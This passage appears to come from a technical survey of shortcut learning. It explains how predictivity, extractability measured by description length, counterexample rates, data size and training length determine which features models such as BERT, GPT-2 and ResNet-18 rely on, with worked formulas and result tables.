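Ravuru and Srivastava found three MNLI features that affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models trained on the same examples, so correlations in the data can't explain the difference. Whether a model uses a feature also seems to depend on how easily it can extract the feature, how often the correlation fails in the training data, and how much of that data there is.

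### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary them separately, they built datasets with two hidden features, a "core" feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a "shortcut" that was usually less predictive. They made each example as follows:

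1. Choose a label y, either −1 or +1.
2. Draw a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a variance of 1.
3. Multiply each value by a scaling factor α and a random direction w in 100 dimensions, and add the results: x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

The sign of each value predicts the label. This prediction is right 90% of the time when the mean is 1.28 and 85% of the time when the mean is 1.04. Scaling a feature changes its availability but not its predictivity, because multiplying a number by 64 does not change its sign.

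Networks learn to use larger-scaled features faster. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, and that change then affects the output in proportion to the same input. In a linear model, a feature scaled 64 times larger therefore starts to influence the output about 64², or 4,096, times as fast.

Some use of the shortcut is justified, since it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier on a grid of 900 points covering the possible values of the two features. If a_s is the share of points where the prediction agrees with the sign of the shortcut, and a_c is the same share for the core feature, their measure is equivalent to

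reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. A network that agrees with the shortcut on 90% of the points and with the core feature on 60% has a reliance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. Hermann and colleagues also report that networks can prefer a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 to a core feature with 0.9 if the shortcut is 64 times larger. But a positive bias shows only that a network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does. The optimal classifier's reliance at these settings works out to about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.53 would still rely slightly more on the core feature than on the shortcut. The paper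 gives that bias for one illustrated network.

The bias increased with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in otherwise identical linear ones, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In another experiment, the researchers passed the core feature through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. This made the core feature harder to recover, and networks relied more on the shortcut.

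Size has a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features, and trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the images. When the two features were equally predictive, bias towards the circle increased with its area. When the circle's area was four times the square's, the classifier was biased towards the circle even if it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photo than the object does, which may partly explain why classifiers rely on them.

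### What the theory predicts

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They found that such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and mean, α × μ. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 outweighs a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once its scale is more than about 1.24 times as large. The rule predicts which feature the network prefers but not how strongly, and it depends on an approximation of the network and the assumption that examples within a class vary little. Under the same assumption, linear networks have no such preference.

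Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that assumption and found that linear networks can favour shortcuts too. They treated the data as clusters, most of them bias-aligned. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the weight that a trained linear network puts on a cluster's direction has the size

w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its mean from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that m = 1, and that a bias-aligned cluster has 95% of the data and a bias-conflicting one 5%. With v = 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33. With v = 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98, so the imbalance hardly matters. Real images of the same kind vary a lot, so the larger variance is probably more realistic.

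A network may also contain information about a feature that it doesn't use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and didn't change when the photo was replaced. The 2026 paper found that the most important components of the networks' weights still respond to the photo.

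### Description length and counterexamples

In the experiments with constructed datasets, the researchers set each feature's availability themselves, but the availability of features in real text has to be measured. Lovering, Jha and colleagues did this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) using minimum description length (MDL), which measures how much information a model needs in order to learn to detect a feature.

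Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a set of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones have the feature. The sender transmits the answers in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on the answers so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total cost in bits is

MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier, trained only on earlier blocks, gives to the correct answer for example i. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences and the first 100 answers cost 1 bit each. If the classifier then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, the total is 237 bits. If it reaches only 0.6, the total is 763 bits. Unlike V-usable information, which scores a finished model, description length also reflects how quickly the model learns.

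Lovering and colleagues studied pairs of features, a target feature t that always determines the label and a spurious feature s that usually appears with it. They expected a model's choice to depend on two measurements:

- relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is above 1 when the target is easier to detect;
- the counterexample rate, which is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target.

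They first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, both features took a few hundred bits to describe, and a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to eliminate errors. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched, describing it took about 398,000 bits, and the network failed even when counterexamples were common. Sending 200,000 answers directly would take only 200,000 bits, so the 398,000 figure shows that the feature was very hard to learn but doesn't measure precisely how hard.

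They then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical.

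For each pair, the researchers found the lowest counterexample rate at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99. These are the rank correlations between that rate and three measures of extractability:

| Model | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
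| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The negative correlations mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's description length alone predicted the required rate of counterexamples about as well as the ratio did. When Lovering and colleagues compared the ratio with the average F1 score instead of this rate, the correlations for the four pretrained models ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.

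When the target feature was clearly easier to extract than the spurious one, models learned to use it even without counterexamples in the training data. Without counterexamples, the spurious feature predicted the label perfectly in that data, so any counting method would flag it, but these models didn't rely on it.

The sentences came from simple grammars, and the researchers note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also kept the training set size nearly constant within each experiment, so it isn't clear whether the share or the number of counterexamples matters. A rate of 0.1% means 200 counterexamples among 200,000 sequences but only two among 2,000 sentences. In MNLI, the 261 examples that contradict the overlap rule make up about 0.07% of the training set.

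### Fine-tuning with rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train chatbots to write high-scoring responses. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with this method in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the target feature and for continuing it negatively if it didn't.

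| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Counterexample rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| even number of spaces | opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| high rating out of ten | the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film" instead of "movie" | opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| dollar sign, after any hash sign | hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| dollar sign, before any hash sign | hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| opening dash | even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

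The last column shows how often GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. When training included no counterexamples, GPT-2's average reward on prompts with only one of the two features was positively correlated with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues report that the correlations are statistically significant, but the main one is based on only six tasks, and they excluded training runs that did poorly on prompts with neither feature.

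In the space-counting task, however, a counterexample rate of 50% sharply reduced the reward on prompts that had both features. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 could not detect the target and learned to write negative text every time. Their features were in the prompts, whereas the length and formatting artifacts in preference data are in the responses, so the results may not apply directly to reward models.

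### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They assume that training finds the rule that allows the shortest description of the data. If describing a rule takes L bits, and encoding each label with its help takes ℓ bits on average, the total for N examples is

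L + Nℓ

A simple rule has a small L but usually a larger ℓ. The more complex rule becomes cheaper when N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex)

Suppose that a digit's colour predicts its label correctly 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Suppose also that the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe, while a shape rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.10 bits per label. The switch from colour to shape should then come at about 2,700 examples. If the colour is right 90% of the time, it should come at about 5,100. A stronger artifact therefore takes more data to overcome, even if the correct rule is no harder to learn.

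To test the theory, the researchers trained networks to predict whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In their first scenario, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when training data was scarce and on shape when they had more data.

In the second scenario, more data made the networks rely on an artifact. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict the label correctly at most 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equally common groups, with the colours for the two labels swapped between them, and added a column of pixels to each image that indicated its group. Each group had 50 possible pixel patterns. Neither the colour nor the pattern was correlated with the label on its own, but together they determined it, much like the code words that Feng and colleagues added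 to SNLI. With a moderate amount of data the networks used shape, but with more data they learned the patterns and relied on shape less.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations, and most predictions were close to the observed values. The theory also predicted out-of-distribution accuracy well for whichever feature was dominant. It was less accurate near a switch because it predicts a sudden change, whereas the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

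This is an impressive result, but to make the predictions, the researchers had to know the features beforehand and be able to isolate them. They estimated L for each feature by training networks from scratch on datasets of many sizes in which only that feature was informative. They tested only small networks on coloured digits.

### When training stops early

The number of training steps can also change which features a model uses, and the compression theory doesn't account for this. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tested the effect with parity features. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether an odd number of bits in a hidden half of the string are 1. A longer string makes the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive.

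These are a Transformer's accuracies for an 18-bit feature that always determined the label. It trained either for at most 10,000 steps or for a number of steps proportional to the size of the dataset:

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
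| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

When trained on 2,400 examples, the Transformer memorised the data without learning the rule. When trained on 80,000 examples for the same number of steps, it learned almost nothing, but it reached perfect accuracy with ten times as many steps. A multilayer perceptron, which is a simpler network, improved steadily with more data even when the number of steps was fixed.

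Paren also found that Transformers performed better than perceptrons when predictivity was low but worse when availability was low. The type of network may therefore affect which artifacts a model uses. However, the Transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, which could also explain the results.

In another test, five easy features each had a predictivity of 0.6, and a harder feature always gave the correct label. With 8,000 examples, the perceptron and the Transformer both reached about 99.9% accuracy, apparently on the training data, but generally failed to use the harder feature when it had ten or more bits. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptron improved, but the Transformer often got worse.

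### Measuring these quantities on natural datasets

To predict whether a model will use a flagged feature, a detector would need the feature's predictivity, the number of counterexamples, the size of the dataset and the length of training. It would also need a measure of how easily that particular model can extract the feature compared with the information the task requires. Researchers can get the first two by counting and already know the dataset size and training length, but extractability is harder to measure.

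Hermann and colleagues tested availability on Waterbirds, whose images are composites, and on photos from CelebA. In both datasets, making the irrelevant feature more predictive affected accuracy far more than it would for an optimal classifier. On Waterbirds, they also made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches of the background or its colour, and classifiers then relied more on the bird. Because enlarging the bird also makes it easier to see, that change on its own doesn't isolate the background's effect.

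Lim and colleagues measured availability directly on the same two datasets. They used a matrix K that records how strongly a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. If g lists the labels that a feature would assign, its availability is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Availability is high when images with the same value of the feature reinforce one another during training. In a pretrained ResNet-18, availability was higher for the shortcut labels than for the correct ones. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions on the test set, so they were not using availability to predict the shortcut in advance. They also note that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

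*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used description length to measure how easily a linear classifier could detect negation and word overlap from models' representations of SNLI, MNLI and FEVER examples. Training meant to reduce reliance on these features made them easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same for every method it tested on MNLI and SNLI except its own. Extractability after fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of reliance. To predict which features a model will rely on, it makes more sense to measure extractability before fine-tuning, as Lovering and colleagues did.

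Learning curves provide a rougher measure of how hard counterexamples are to learn. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) trained models on equal numbers of examples from HANS and from PAWS, in which questions with very similar wording may have different meanings. Accuracy soon reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS it was only about 90% even with all 11,990 examples. HANS may be easier partly because its sentences come from templates. Still, the difference suggests that the number of counterexamples needed depends heavily on what a model must learn from them.

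None of these studies combined all the measurements to predict which features a model would use on a natural dataset. One could adapt Lovering and colleagues' procedure to word overlap in MNLI by measuring how quickly a pretrained model learns to separate examples that support the overlap rule from those that contradict it. But 261 counterexamples may be too few for a reliable estimate, and stronger artifacts would have even fewer.
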